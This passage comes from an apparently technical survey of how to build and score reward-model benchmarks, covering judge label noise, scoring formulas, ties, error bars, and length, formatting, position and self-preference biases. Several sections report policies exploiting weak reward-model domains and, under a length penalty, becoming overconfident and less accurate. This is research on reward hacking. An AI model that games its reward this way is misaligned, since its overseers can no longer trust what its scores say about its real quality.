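Grayzel also combined three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs. When a proof needed all three judges to pass it, experts had failed 14.5% of the proofs that passed. With a majority vote, the share rose to 25.6%. The published figures imply that about 11% of the proofs rejected under the unanimous rule were actually good, compared with about 5% under the majority vote. Putting these error rates into the formula gives the highest expected score for a perfect reward model.

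| Rule for a pass | One rejected proof | Nine rejected proofs |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges | 87% | 54% |
| Majority | 85% | 61% |

The stricter rule is slightly better for pairs but worse for the one-to-nine format, because it leaves more good proofs among the rejected ones. A better rule for either format is to take chosen proofs only from those that all three judges pass, take rejected proofs only from those that all three fail, and send the rest to a person. *Proof-RM* (2026) also uses three language models to label proofs as true or false at scale, but for training data.

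*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, combines labelling by language models and people. Two models first label the steps in each solution. Where they agree, people check only a sample. Where they differ slightly, two people label the solution independently and a third resolves disputes. In the sample of 200 solutions on which the models agreed, the two human reviewers placed the errors in the same steps more than 95% of the time. This agreement between reviewers doesn't by itself give the models' error rate.

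Judges can also make the same mistake, particularly if they come from one model family, so a designer still has to audit the labels they agree on. If the error rate is 5%, checking 450 randomly chosen labels estimates it to within about two percentage points. The audit matters most in fields such as law and medicine. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that human step labels cost more in these fields than in mathematics, and that developers often use language models to label the steps instead.

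### Running cost

A reward model that outputs a number processes each answer once, which takes little compute, while a generative reward model may write a long analysis before its verdict. At Grayzel's prices, rating the 4,830 solutions in RewardMATH would cost about $8 with GPT-OSS-120B and $780 with Claude Opus 4.7. The actual cost may be lower, because high-school problems should need less text than olympiad proofs. Rating the 512,000 answers needed to measure γ would cost about $83,000 with Opus.

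The test format also affects cost. Malik and colleagues tested generative models on RewardBench 2 in two ways: choosing the best of four answers, which takes one call per question, and rating each answer separately, which takes four. They reported the better result for each model. Across Grayzel's repeated runs, the agreement of the less stable judges had a standard deviation of about two points, so a designer who wants to distinguish generative models that are a few points apart should plan several runs.

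### Saturation and renewal

A benchmark is saturated when the leading scores are so close to the label ceiling that the remaining gaps could be due to label errors or chance. Reward models can saturate a benchmark without mastering the task. *AceMath* found that models close to the ceiling on RewardBench's mathematics items could still do badly on RewardMATH.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) argues that fixed public test sets also become less reliable as developers tune their models to them, deliberately or not. It compares reward models on the cases where they disagree most. Disagreement also shows which new pairs are worth labelling. If two reward models rank 9,000 of 10,000 new pairs the same way, only the other 1,000 can show which model is more accurate. Labelling those 1,000 gives the exact difference between the models'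 accuracies on the whole set, but not the accuracy of either model.

A designer can renew a benchmark in stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. Recheck the items that the best reward models get wrong, along with a random sample of the rest. Correct the labels, publish a new version number and rescore every reward model.
2. Keep the questions but collect new answers from current policies, whose mistakes may differ from those of older models. ProcessBench's solutions all date from 2024 or before.
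3. Replace questions that no longer separate reward models, or that have leaked into training data, and keep some of the new ones private.
4. Run a group of older reward models on both versions. Part of the drop in scores from RewardBench to RewardBench 2, for example, may come from comparing four answers instead of two. Scoring the new items as pairs too would show how much.

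## Turning rewards into a benchmark score

The same rewards can produce very different scores, depending on the formula. In the treasure problem, the invented reward model gave the correct solution a reward of 2.1, one wrong solution 2.4, and the other eight 1.8 or less. Three common formulas turn those ten rewards into 0%, 89% and 0.5.

| Formula | Calculation for the treasure problem | Result | Chance level, one correct among ten | Chance level, one correct among four |
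|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-many accuracy | One wrong solution outscored the correct one | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Matrix score | The correct solution won 8 of 9 comparisons | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| Reciprocal rank | The correct solution came second, so 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

A benchmark averages these results over all its questions. Averaging the last one, the reciprocal rank, gives the mean reciprocal rank, which here uses the ranks of answers instead of reward models. Its chance level for ten answers is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10, or about 0.29. Kim reports the mean reciprocal rank for RewardMATH alongside one-to-many accuracy, which gives a reward model no credit for ranking the correct solution second.

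The choice of formula can also change which reward model scores higher. Suppose model A always ranks the correct solution second of ten, while model B ranks it first on half the questions and last on the other half. A has the higher matrix score (89% versus 50%), but B has the higher one-to-many accuracy (50% versus 0%). For best-of-10, B is the better choice, because A would return a wrong answer every time.

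Some benchmarks instead report how often the selected answer is correct. *AceMath* does this with eight answers drawn from a pool of 64, and any number of the eight may be correct. The chance level is the share of correct answers in the pool, and the highest possible score is the share of draws that contain at least one correct answer. These two values depend on which models supplied the answers, so a benchmark that uses this measure should publish both values next to its scores.

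### Harder format or harder answers

The accuracy of internlm2-7b-reward fell from 94.9% on the original pairs to 37.3% when the correct answer had to beat nine incorrect ones. If a reward model won each comparison 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would win all nine about 63% of the time (0.95⁹), so the stricter format alone can't explain the drop.

The comparisons aren't independent, because all nine use the same correct solution. If that solution gets a high reward, it tends to win every comparison, and if it gets a low one, it tends to lose several at once. The losses are therefore concentrated on fewer questions, so the share of questions with no losses should be above the 63% (0.95⁹) that independence predicts. This effect can be large. With random scores, the correct solution comes first 10% of the time, while independence would predict 0.2% (0.5⁹). In the worst case,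 no two losses fall on the same question, so nine comparisons with 5% error each would produce losses on 45% of questions and leave 55% without any.

The rest of the drop must come from harder answers. Kim and colleagues found that rewriting the human solutions alone lowered this reward model's pairwise accuracy to 79.3%, and also taking the errors from random models lowered it to 75.1%.

A simple model predicts the effect of the format fairly well. Assume that the rewards of correct and incorrect solutions follow bell curves of equal width. If $p$ is the pairwise accuracy, the chance of beating all nine errors is

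$$\int \varphi(t-d)\,\Phi(t)^9\,dt, \qquad d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. The table compares this prediction with the published scores.

| Reward model | One error | Three errors | Nine errors | Nine, if independent | Nine, with bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 67.5 | 40.2 | 20.5 | 2.9 | 24 |
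| internlm2-7b-reward | 75.1 | 55.1 | 37.3 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 86.1 | 72.9 | 55.1 | 26.0 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 88.9 | 74.4 | 59.4 | 34.7 | 59 |

If rewards are normally distributed, a pairwise accuracy of 95% would correspond to about 77% when the correct response must outscore nine incorrect ones. Designers can use this as a rough conversion between formats, but it's safer to also publish the matrix score, because it has the same chance level as a pairwise benchmark.

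*You Only Judge Once* (2026) also shows a clear gap between formats, on a benchmark of answers about videos. Skywork-VL-Reward scored 74.4% on pairs and 46.7% when it had to pick the best answer in a set. R1-Reward scored six points lower on pairs, at 68.4%, but only about two points lower at picking the best answer, at 44.8%.

### Strict accuracy or the matrix score

When a question has several correct answers, Kim and colleagues' accuracy metric requires every correct answer to outscore every incorrect one. Suppose three correct solutions to the treasure problem get 2.6, 2.1 and 1.5, and three wrong ones get 2.4, 1.8 and 0.4. The correct solutions outscore the wrong ones in six of the nine comparisons, so the matrix score is 67%, but the question fails under the accuracy metric. Best-of-6 would still return a correct solution. The accuracy metric is therefore more demanding than best-of-N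 in this format, and random scores would pass only 5% of the time.

*Cheems* (2025), which covers Chinese-language reward models, uses the same all-or-nothing rule for answers ranked in more than two levels and calls it exact match. The chance level can then be very low, such as 1 in 120 for five answers in a strict order.

Kim and colleagues found that strict accuracy correlates more strongly than the matrix score with γ and best-of-N results, but less strongly with PPO results. The table gives r² when three correct answers are compared with three incorrect ones and MetaMATH-Mistral-7B is the policy. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

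| Formula | γ | Best-of-64 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Matrix score | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

They attribute this to PPO's need for a stable learning signal. That is plausible, because PPO learns from all the answers it samples, not only the top one, and the matrix score counts every comparison that a reward model gets right.

But the published scores also allow a less interesting explanation, that the matrix score has a higher r² only because its points lie closer to a straight line, not because it ranks the reward models better. The two formulas put the ten reward models used in PPO in almost the same order, and each has a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the PPO results. Strict accuracy spreads the best reward models far apart (31.3, 34.1 and 39.4), while their PPO results are nearly equal. A developer choosing a reward model from this group would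 have made the same choice with either formula.

Wen and colleagues also found little difference between formulas. With five answers per question, they compared how well pairwise accuracy over all the answers, mean reciprocal rank, best-of-5 and several rank correlations predicted the normalised drop ratio. Their Spearman correlations with that ratio ranged only from 0.650 to 0.677 under best-of-N and from 0.658 to 0.688 under PPO. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between random draws.

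Expected calibration error was the only metric that clearly failed, with correlations of 0.173 and 0.063. It measures whether responses that a reward model gives a 90% chance of winning actually win 90% of the time. Gehrmann recommends that benchmarks check calibration, which may be useful for diagnosis, but Wen and colleagues' results don't support ranking reward models by it.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the paper that introduced PPE. AUC is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one, so for a single question it equals the matrix score with ties counted as half. They compared it with measures such as the accuracy of the answer the reward model selects from 32. AUC correlated more strongly with users' votes on the trained policies. However, they trained those policies with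 direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, so the result may not carry over to PPO.

One-to-many accuracy is the natural main score for a benchmark meant for best-of-N. The matrix score is a reasonable choice for PPO, though there is little evidence for it. Both are computed from the same rewards, so a benchmark can report both without scoring any more responses.

### Combining step scores

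A benchmark has to combine a process reward model's step scores, usually between 0 and 1, into one reward before it can compare solutions. The common methods are to multiply the scores, take the lowest, or take the last. Kim and colleagues added the geometric mean, which for $n$ steps with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is

$$(s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n)^{1/n}$$

They introduced it because multiplying the step scores penalizes long solutions. The table uses invented scores to show this penalty and the effect of one clearly wrong step.

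| Solution | Product | Minimum | Last step | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, all 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 15 steps, all 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 steps, the third 0.10, the rest 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 15 steps, the third 0.10, the rest 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

When step scores are multiplied, a sound solution loses 0.31 just by having ten more steps. The geometric mean removes this length penalty but dilutes an error in a long solution, so the faulty 15-step solution gets 0.82, more than a sound solution whose steps all score 0.80. The minimum catches the error at either length, although with noisy scores a longer solution is more likely to get a low score by chance. Using the last step's score works only if the reward model lowers its scores for every step after an error.

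If all solutions to a question have the same number of steps, the product and the geometric mean rank them identically. This is another reason to match step counts when choosing the solutions.

The method used to combine step scores into one response score can change results noticeably. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* gives best-of-8 results for the policy Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct on seven test sets. With the reward model RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, average accuracy was 69.4% for the product, 67.5% for the minimum and 66.6% for the last step. Most of the difference came from one test set, MMLU STEM, where accuracy was 83.4% for the product and 67.1% for the last step. With Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, the three averages were within 0.1 points of each other.

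The product of the step scores can do best in practice despite its bias against longer solutions, possibly because a policy's longer solutions are more often wrong. A benchmark should use the method that the reward model's developers recommend or that the user plans to apply, and name it beside the score. If no method is specified, running all four takes no extra computation once the steps have scores.

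### Ties

Language models used as judges often give several solutions the same mark. Suppose a judge gives the correct solution and four wrong ones 8 out of 10, and gives the other five wrong ones lower marks. If a tie counts as a loss, one-to-many accuracy is 0 and the matrix score is 5/9, or 56%. If the benchmark breaks ties at random, the correct solution comes first one time in five, so the expected accuracy is 20%. Giving half credit for each tie raises the matrix score to 7/9, or 78%.

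If ties count as losses, a judge that gives every solution the same score gets 0%, while random guessing gets 10%. Breaking ties at random avoids this and matches what best-of-N would deliver if it picked at random among the top-scoring answers. The share of questions with a tie for the top score is also worth publishing, because it shows whether a judge fails by scoring a wrong answer highest or by giving several answers the same top score.

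Two answers can also be equally good. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy so that a reward model is right about a pair when the difference between its two rewards has the same sign (positive, negative or zero) as the true difference. For two equally good answers, it would have to give exactly equal rewards, which a model that outputs decimals almost never does. Frick and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out pairs that the human voter called a tie.

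Malik and colleagues test such cases directly in the Ties domain of RewardBench 2. One question asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. The score is a weighted combination of two tests:

1. Every correct answer must outscore every incorrect one.
2. The gap between the correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers.

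Suppose "red" gets 3.0, the other six colors get between 2.2 and 2.8, and the highest-scoring incorrect answer, "brown", gets 1.9. The reward model passes the first test but fails the second, because the correct answers differ by up to 0.8 and "brown" is only 0.3 below the lowest of them. If "brown" got 1.0, the model would pass both. Training with a reward model that scores "red" far above the other colors would make the policy give that answer every time, although the others are just as good.

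Mathematics has similar cases, such as a problem that asks for any integer solution of an equation, or a theorem with two valid proofs. A designer can apply the same two tests to them.

### Error bars

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about ±8 points with 129 items and ±4 points with 500, so halving the margin takes about four times as many items.

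The matrix score uses nine comparisons on each of 129 questions, or 1,161 in total. Putting that number into the formula gives ±2.6 points, which is too small because comparisons on the same question tend to succeed or fail together. The correct standard error is the standard deviation of the 129 per-question matrix scores, divided by √129. Redrawing the answers many times, as *AceMath* does, removes the randomness from the choice of answers but not from the choice of questions.

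### Comparing two reward models

Overlapping margins of error don't show that two reward models are equally good. Both models answer the same questions, and the questions that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. Here is an invented result on 129 items:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 74 | 16 |
| A wrong | 5 | 34 |

A scores 69.8% and B 61.2%, a difference of 8.5 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives a margin of ±11.6 points on the difference, so the lead could be chance. A paired comparison uses the 21 items on which the models disagree. If $b$ items favor A and $c$ favor B, the margin is

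$$\pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This comes to ±6.8 points, so A is probably better. As a check, if a fair coin decided each of the 21 items, the split would be at least as uneven as 16 to 5 only about 2.7% of the time. Such comparisons require a benchmark to publish each reward model's result on every item, not just the totals.

Even paired comparisons will produce false leads in a table of many models. Twenty reward models make 190 pairs, and if all twenty were equally good, nine or ten pairs would still show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance.

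### Averages that hide a weak domain

The reward model with the best average may not be the best at mathematics, and a reward model whose average is above chance can still do worse than chance in one domain. In Frick and colleagues' 2024 results, internLM2-7B-Reward averaged 60% over five domains but scored the correct program higher in only 44% of pairs from MBPP-Plus, a set of coding problems.

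An unweighted average also gives small domains a large influence. RewardBench 2 averages its six domains this way. Ties has 102 questions and Focus has 495, so each Ties question counts almost five times as much as a Focus question. If Ties is treated as a simple percentage, the average for the leading model in the paper's table has a margin of error of about ±2 points. About 90% of the variance comes from Ties, mathematics and precise instruction following, which together have less than a quarter of the questions.

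Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's weaker domains predict training results better than its average does. They rescaled the scores in each category to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then ranked the reward models by different quantiles of their category scores. For nearly every metric, lower quantiles correlated more strongly with users' votes on the trained policies, reaching 0.80 for accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. The study covered only nine reward models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

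The rescaling matters because precise instruction following is the lowest score for all 21 leading models in the RewardBench 2 table, so ranking them by their lowest raw score would rank them on that domain alone. The lowest score is also noisier than the average, because it tends to come from the domain where chance lowered the model's score the most. A benchmark can publish the lowest rescaled score next to the average, with the number of questions in each domain.

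## Controlling for length, formatting, answer order and judge preference

A reward model can score well on a benchmark by rewarding how an answer looks. Liu and colleagues show this with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. A 2024 reward model gave 4.48 to the correct description, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" incorrectly replaced by "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66.

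Reward models learn from their training data to favor longer answers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer answer is the chosen one 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Training turns this mild imbalance into a much stronger link between length and reward.

Benchmarks can contain similar clues. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* notes that chosen solutions in RewardBench's mathematics items often put the final answer in a box, while rejected ones put it after the marker "# Answer".

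### Three styles and nine comparisons

RM-Bench deliberately varies the style of its answers. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o several times per question and kept one correct and one incorrect answer, so both came from the same model. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) from each answer and summarized the plain version. Each question therefore has three versions of the chosen answer and three of the rejected answer.

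| Domain | Questions | Concise, average tokens | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 441 | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 228 | 503 | 628 | 664 |

(The lengths are for chosen answers. Rejected ones are similar, though somewhat longer in chat and safety.)

The benchmark compares every chosen style with every rejected style, which gives a 3×3 grid. Here is the grid for one question, with invented rewards in brackets:

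| | Rejected, concise (0.6) | Rejected, detailed (1.5) | Rejected, Markdown (1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, concise (1.2) | Win | Loss | Loss |
| Chosen, detailed (2.1) | Win | Win | Win |
| Chosen, Markdown (2.3) | Win | Win | Win |

- Easy accuracy covers the three cells below the diagonal, where the chosen answer has the more elaborate style. All three are wins, so it is 100%.
- Normal accuracy covers the diagonal, where the styles match. It is also 100%.
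- Hard accuracy covers the three cells above the diagonal, where the rejected answer has the more elaborate style. One of the three is a win, so it is 33%.

The average is 78%. This reward model adds 0.6 for correctness, 0.9 for detail and 0.2 for Markdown. Because detail adds more than correctness, the concise correct answer loses to both longer wrong ones. The detailed correct answer still beats the formatted wrong one, since Markdown adds less than correctness. In the real benchmark, each cell holds the share of questions in a domain for which the correct answer wins.

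The grid doesn't fully separate formatting from length, because the Markdown versions are also longer, by 44% in mathematics. A designer can separate them by adding or removing markup without changing the words.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average in the 2024 paper, with 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. The overall Hard figure averages four domains, so the model's accuracy in the other two, chat and safety, must have averaged about 64%.

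These scores are now out of date. In the table below, the best RM-Bench result comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and the best 2026 result comes from *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its system, OpenRS, has an unmodified language model compare two answers on criteria written for that pair.

| Model | Date | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
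| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | July 2025 | 74.4 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | July 2025 | 92.8 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | July 2025 | 96.0 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| OpenRS with Qwen3-235B | February 2026 | 93.0 | – | – | – |

Jia and colleagues say a score of 93.0 beats the strongest open reward model, but their table includes only the Skywork model that scored 92.8, not the one that scored 96.0.

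The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 points to 4. Part of that is because accuracy can't exceed 100%, which squeezes gaps near the top. A bell-curve model gives a fairer comparison. Let $c$ be the reward advantage of a correct answer and $s$ the advantage of a more elaborate style, both in standard deviations of the reward difference. Then

$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(c+s), \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(c), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(c-s)$$

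For the 2024 leader, $c$ is about 0.67 and $s$ about 0.66, so style counted about as much as correctness. For the model that scored 96.0, $c$ is about 1.87 and $s$ about 0.23. The estimate is rough because it treats four domains as one, but it suggests that the improvement came from both better judgement of content and less weight on style. Both models have 8 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the improvement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes it to the training data, 26 million curated pairs. The 40M version adds discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

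Not all models trained on other data have caught up. The new 8-billion-parameter judge in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, from November 2026, averages 75.7 and scores lowest on code, at 64.2. The better diffusion reward model from Wang and colleagues averages 68.8. In *Patterning in Practice*, Gemma 2 9B trained on an older Skywork dataset scored 42.4% on Hard, below the 2024 leader.

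A good RM-Bench score may also not carry over to other tests of style. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a second test from human votes in which the preferred answer had the less favored style. Their five reward models averaged 52.5% on RM-Bench Hard but 32.8% on the votes, with gaps ranging from 7.6 to 37 points. Some of the difference is probably noise, since selecting votes that go against the usual preference also selects voters' mistakes. The five models didn't include the model that scored 96.0.

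The same reward model can also score differently in different papers. The RM-Bench paper reports 50.7% on Hard for internlm2-20b-reward, while the paper *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 62.8%. A designer should rerun older reward models with the same code as newer ones before measuring progress.

### Correcting too far

Hard accuracy on its own can reward a bias against elaborate answers. In the 2024 table, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, so it did worse when the correct answer was the more elaborate one. A designer should therefore publish Easy minus Hard, with its sign, next to Normal accuracy. The difference is −11.9 points for SOLAR and +42.4 for the 2024 leader.

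*Patterning in Practice* shows how a correction can reduce one error while increasing the other. The method estimates how each training pair affects performance on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons, then reweights the pairs and retrains the reward model.

| Change in accuracy, points | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target set by difficulty only | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
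| Target set by difficulty and domain | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |

With the simpler target, the gain on Hard nearly equaled the loss on Easy, and accuracy collapsed on safety questions that the policy should answer. The finer target did better on RM-Bench but worse on RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 is the fairer test because the weights were fitted to RM-Bench.

Fein and colleagues also found leading reward models that overcorrect for length. For grade-school mathematics questions, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length (184 and 171 words on average), then with a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An older reward model based on DeBERTa favored the padded answers. Several newer models, trained on data curated to prevent this preference, picked the correct answer less often once it was padded.

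### Biases that persist in current reward models

Fein and colleagues tested the same five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art, for other biases.

| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Against hedging | Begin the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Toward the user's view | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the reward model gets right | It favored the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time |
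| Toward a position | Move the correct option among A, B, C and D | Results varied by 2% to 28% between positions |
| Toward a model's style | Correlate rewards with how typical an answer is of each of ten language models | Correlations of 0.08 to 0.12 on average, ignoring sign |

They then tried a simple correction. For hedging, they averaged the reward model's internal representations of hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and removed the resulting direction from every representation. The correction reduced the biases involving length, hedging and, in three of the models, position. It failed for agreement with users, because weakening agreement with users who were wrong also weakened agreement with users who were right.

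A benchmark can add these tests to items it already has. For hedging, it needs four versions of an answer, which a good reward model should rank in this order: direct and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, direct and wrong. The order of the two wrong answers matters because all five reward models preferred the confident version to the hedged one.

### Answer order and a judge's own model family

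A benchmark should run every pair in both orders when it tests a generative judge that reads two answers together, because the order can affect the judge's preference. A reward model that scores each answer separately doesn't have this problem. Jia and colleagues run both orders with OpenRS and accept a preference only if the two runs agree. Otherwise they record a tie.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders:

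| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Picks the correct answer both times | 70 |
| Picks the incorrect answer both times | 10 |
| Picks whichever answer comes first | 16 |
| Picks whichever answer comes second | 4 |

The judge's verdict changes with the answer order in 20% of pairs. It would score 86% if the correct answer always came first and 74% if it always came second. Requiring the judge to pick the correct answer in both orders gives 70%. Some reversals could be random, but random ones should favor first and second place about equally. Here the split is 16 to 4 in favor of first place. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so this judge probably favors the first answer. For a judge that picks the best of four answers, four rotations put each answer in every position once.

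Pan and colleagues also warn of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own output. A benchmark with known correct answers can extend the test to the judge's model family by pairing wrong answers from that family with right answers from another, and the reverse. Judges from other families should see the same pairs. These error rates are invented:

| Pair | Judge from family A | Judges from other families |
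|---|---|---|
| A's wrong answer against B's right one | 18% | 14% |
| B's wrong answer against A's right one | 10% | 11% |
| Difference | 8 points | 3 points |

The other judges also make more mistakes when the wrong answer comes from A, perhaps because A's mistakes are harder to spot. Subtracting their 3 points leaves 5 points of self-preference. Some of that may arise because the judge misses errors it would have made itself. Having a third model reword both answers can help tell the causes apart. If the gap disappears, the judge was probably reacting to familiar wording.

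The recent figures from Fein and colleagues concern reward models that output a number, so they are only a rough guide to generative judges. The 2% to 28% range for position comes from moving options within a text, not from swapping two answers. Fein and colleagues measured style by how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with the others. The average correlation with reward was weak, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings.

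A judge's written explanation doesn't rule out such biases. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, training a judge only on its final verdicts raised their accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its reasons were less often sound, with the accuracy of its judgements on individual criteria falling from 58.6% to 54.3%. Training it on the individual criteria as well raised verdict accuracy to 76.7% and criterion accuracy to 65.8%.

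### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that when a developer removes one bias from the reward, a policy trained to maximize that reward will exploit another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

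| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free form | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a test with only those questions would have missed the damage. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained policy, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't the cause.

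The experiment covers one policy and one reward model. Fein and colleagues classify that reward model as one that already undervalues long answers, so the penalty may have targeted a bias the model didn't have. The result is still a useful warning, since a developer could easily make the same mistake.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N. One correction estimates how reward varies with length across all questions and subtracts that effect. On questions from AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, it cut the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same question, and in those comparisons the correction left the four newer reward models favoring shorter answers. For three of them, the new bias was larger than the original one. On grade-school mathematics,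 the correction left all five favoring longer answers.

The invented example below shows how this can happen. The model's rewards do not depend on answer length within each question, but the second question has longer answers and higher rewards.

| Question | Words in the answer | Original reward | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | 100 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| | 200 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
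| Explain how vaccines work | 500 | 3.0 | 0.65 |
| | 600 | 3.0 | 0.18 |

In the best-fit line for all four answers, reward rises by 0.47 per 100 words. Subtracting this trend brings the overall correlation between length and reward to zero, but the shorter answer now gets the higher reward on both questions. A benchmark should therefore measure the relationship between length and reward within each question.

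Even that isn't enough to show that a correction works. Lamparth and colleagues proved that four cases can look identical on a fixed test set and differ only in the starting policy, yet lead to four different outcomes after training:

1. True reward rises and no other bias changes.
2. True reward rises, but another bias changes too.
3. Another bias changes and true reward doesn't improve.
4. True reward falls because the correction went too far.

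The proof covers any score calculated from a fixed test set, including RM-Bench's, even if the true reward of every answer is known. It shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are. None of the 30 published corrections surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another problem.

They advise testing a correction with at least two starting policies, either under best-of-N or in training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They argue that benchmark builders need to make such tests possible. One inexpensive way would be to publish a large set of stored answers from two unrelated policies. A developer could then select answers with the original and the corrected reward model and compare the selections without training anything. This comparison would still catch only the biases that the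 benchmark measures.

### When length and format are part of quality

A benchmark shouldn't penalize a reward model for every preference for longer answers, because readers often want a fuller answer and a mathematics solution that shows its steps is easier to check. Fein and colleagues ask only that extra words not lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer, so rewards can still depend on length.

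RM-Bench largely meets this standard because it never compares two correct answers. Suppose the reward model in the worked grid gave 1.5 points for correctness, and still gave 0.9 for detail and 0.2 for Markdown. It would get all nine comparisons right while preferring the detailed correct answer to the concise one.

The objection is stronger in chat, where the benchmark can pair a correct answer of about 40 tokens with a formatted answer of nearly 500 that contains a factual error. Some users might reasonably prefer the longer answer if the error is minor. In mathematics and code, summaries can also omit a necessary step or a line of a program. A reward model that gives a summary a lower score for that omission then loses a point.

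A benchmark can allow for this in several ways:

- Check every restyled answer again, with unit tests for code and a comparison of steps for mathematics, and discard any whose content has changed.
- Make two kinds of long answer, one padded with repetition and one with a useful addition such as a check of the result. A reward model should gain nothing from the padding but may reward the addition.
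- When a question asks for a length or format, such as "answer in one sentence", count it as part of correctness.
- Where people might disagree, collect their preferences between correct answers in different styles and report agreement with those preferences separately from correctness.
- Publish all nine cells of the grid for each domain, so that a developer can give more weight to the comparisons that resemble the policy's own answers.

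## Testing that small errors lower the reward and harmless rewording does not

A reward should fall when a change makes an answer wrong, and it should hardly move when only the wording changes. A benchmark needs both tests, because a reward model can pass one and fail the other. In this invented example, three reward models score three answers to "Solve 3x + 5 = 20":

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
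|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15, so x = 5. | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Taking 5 from each side leaves 3x = 15, which gives x = 5. | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15, so x = 3. | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

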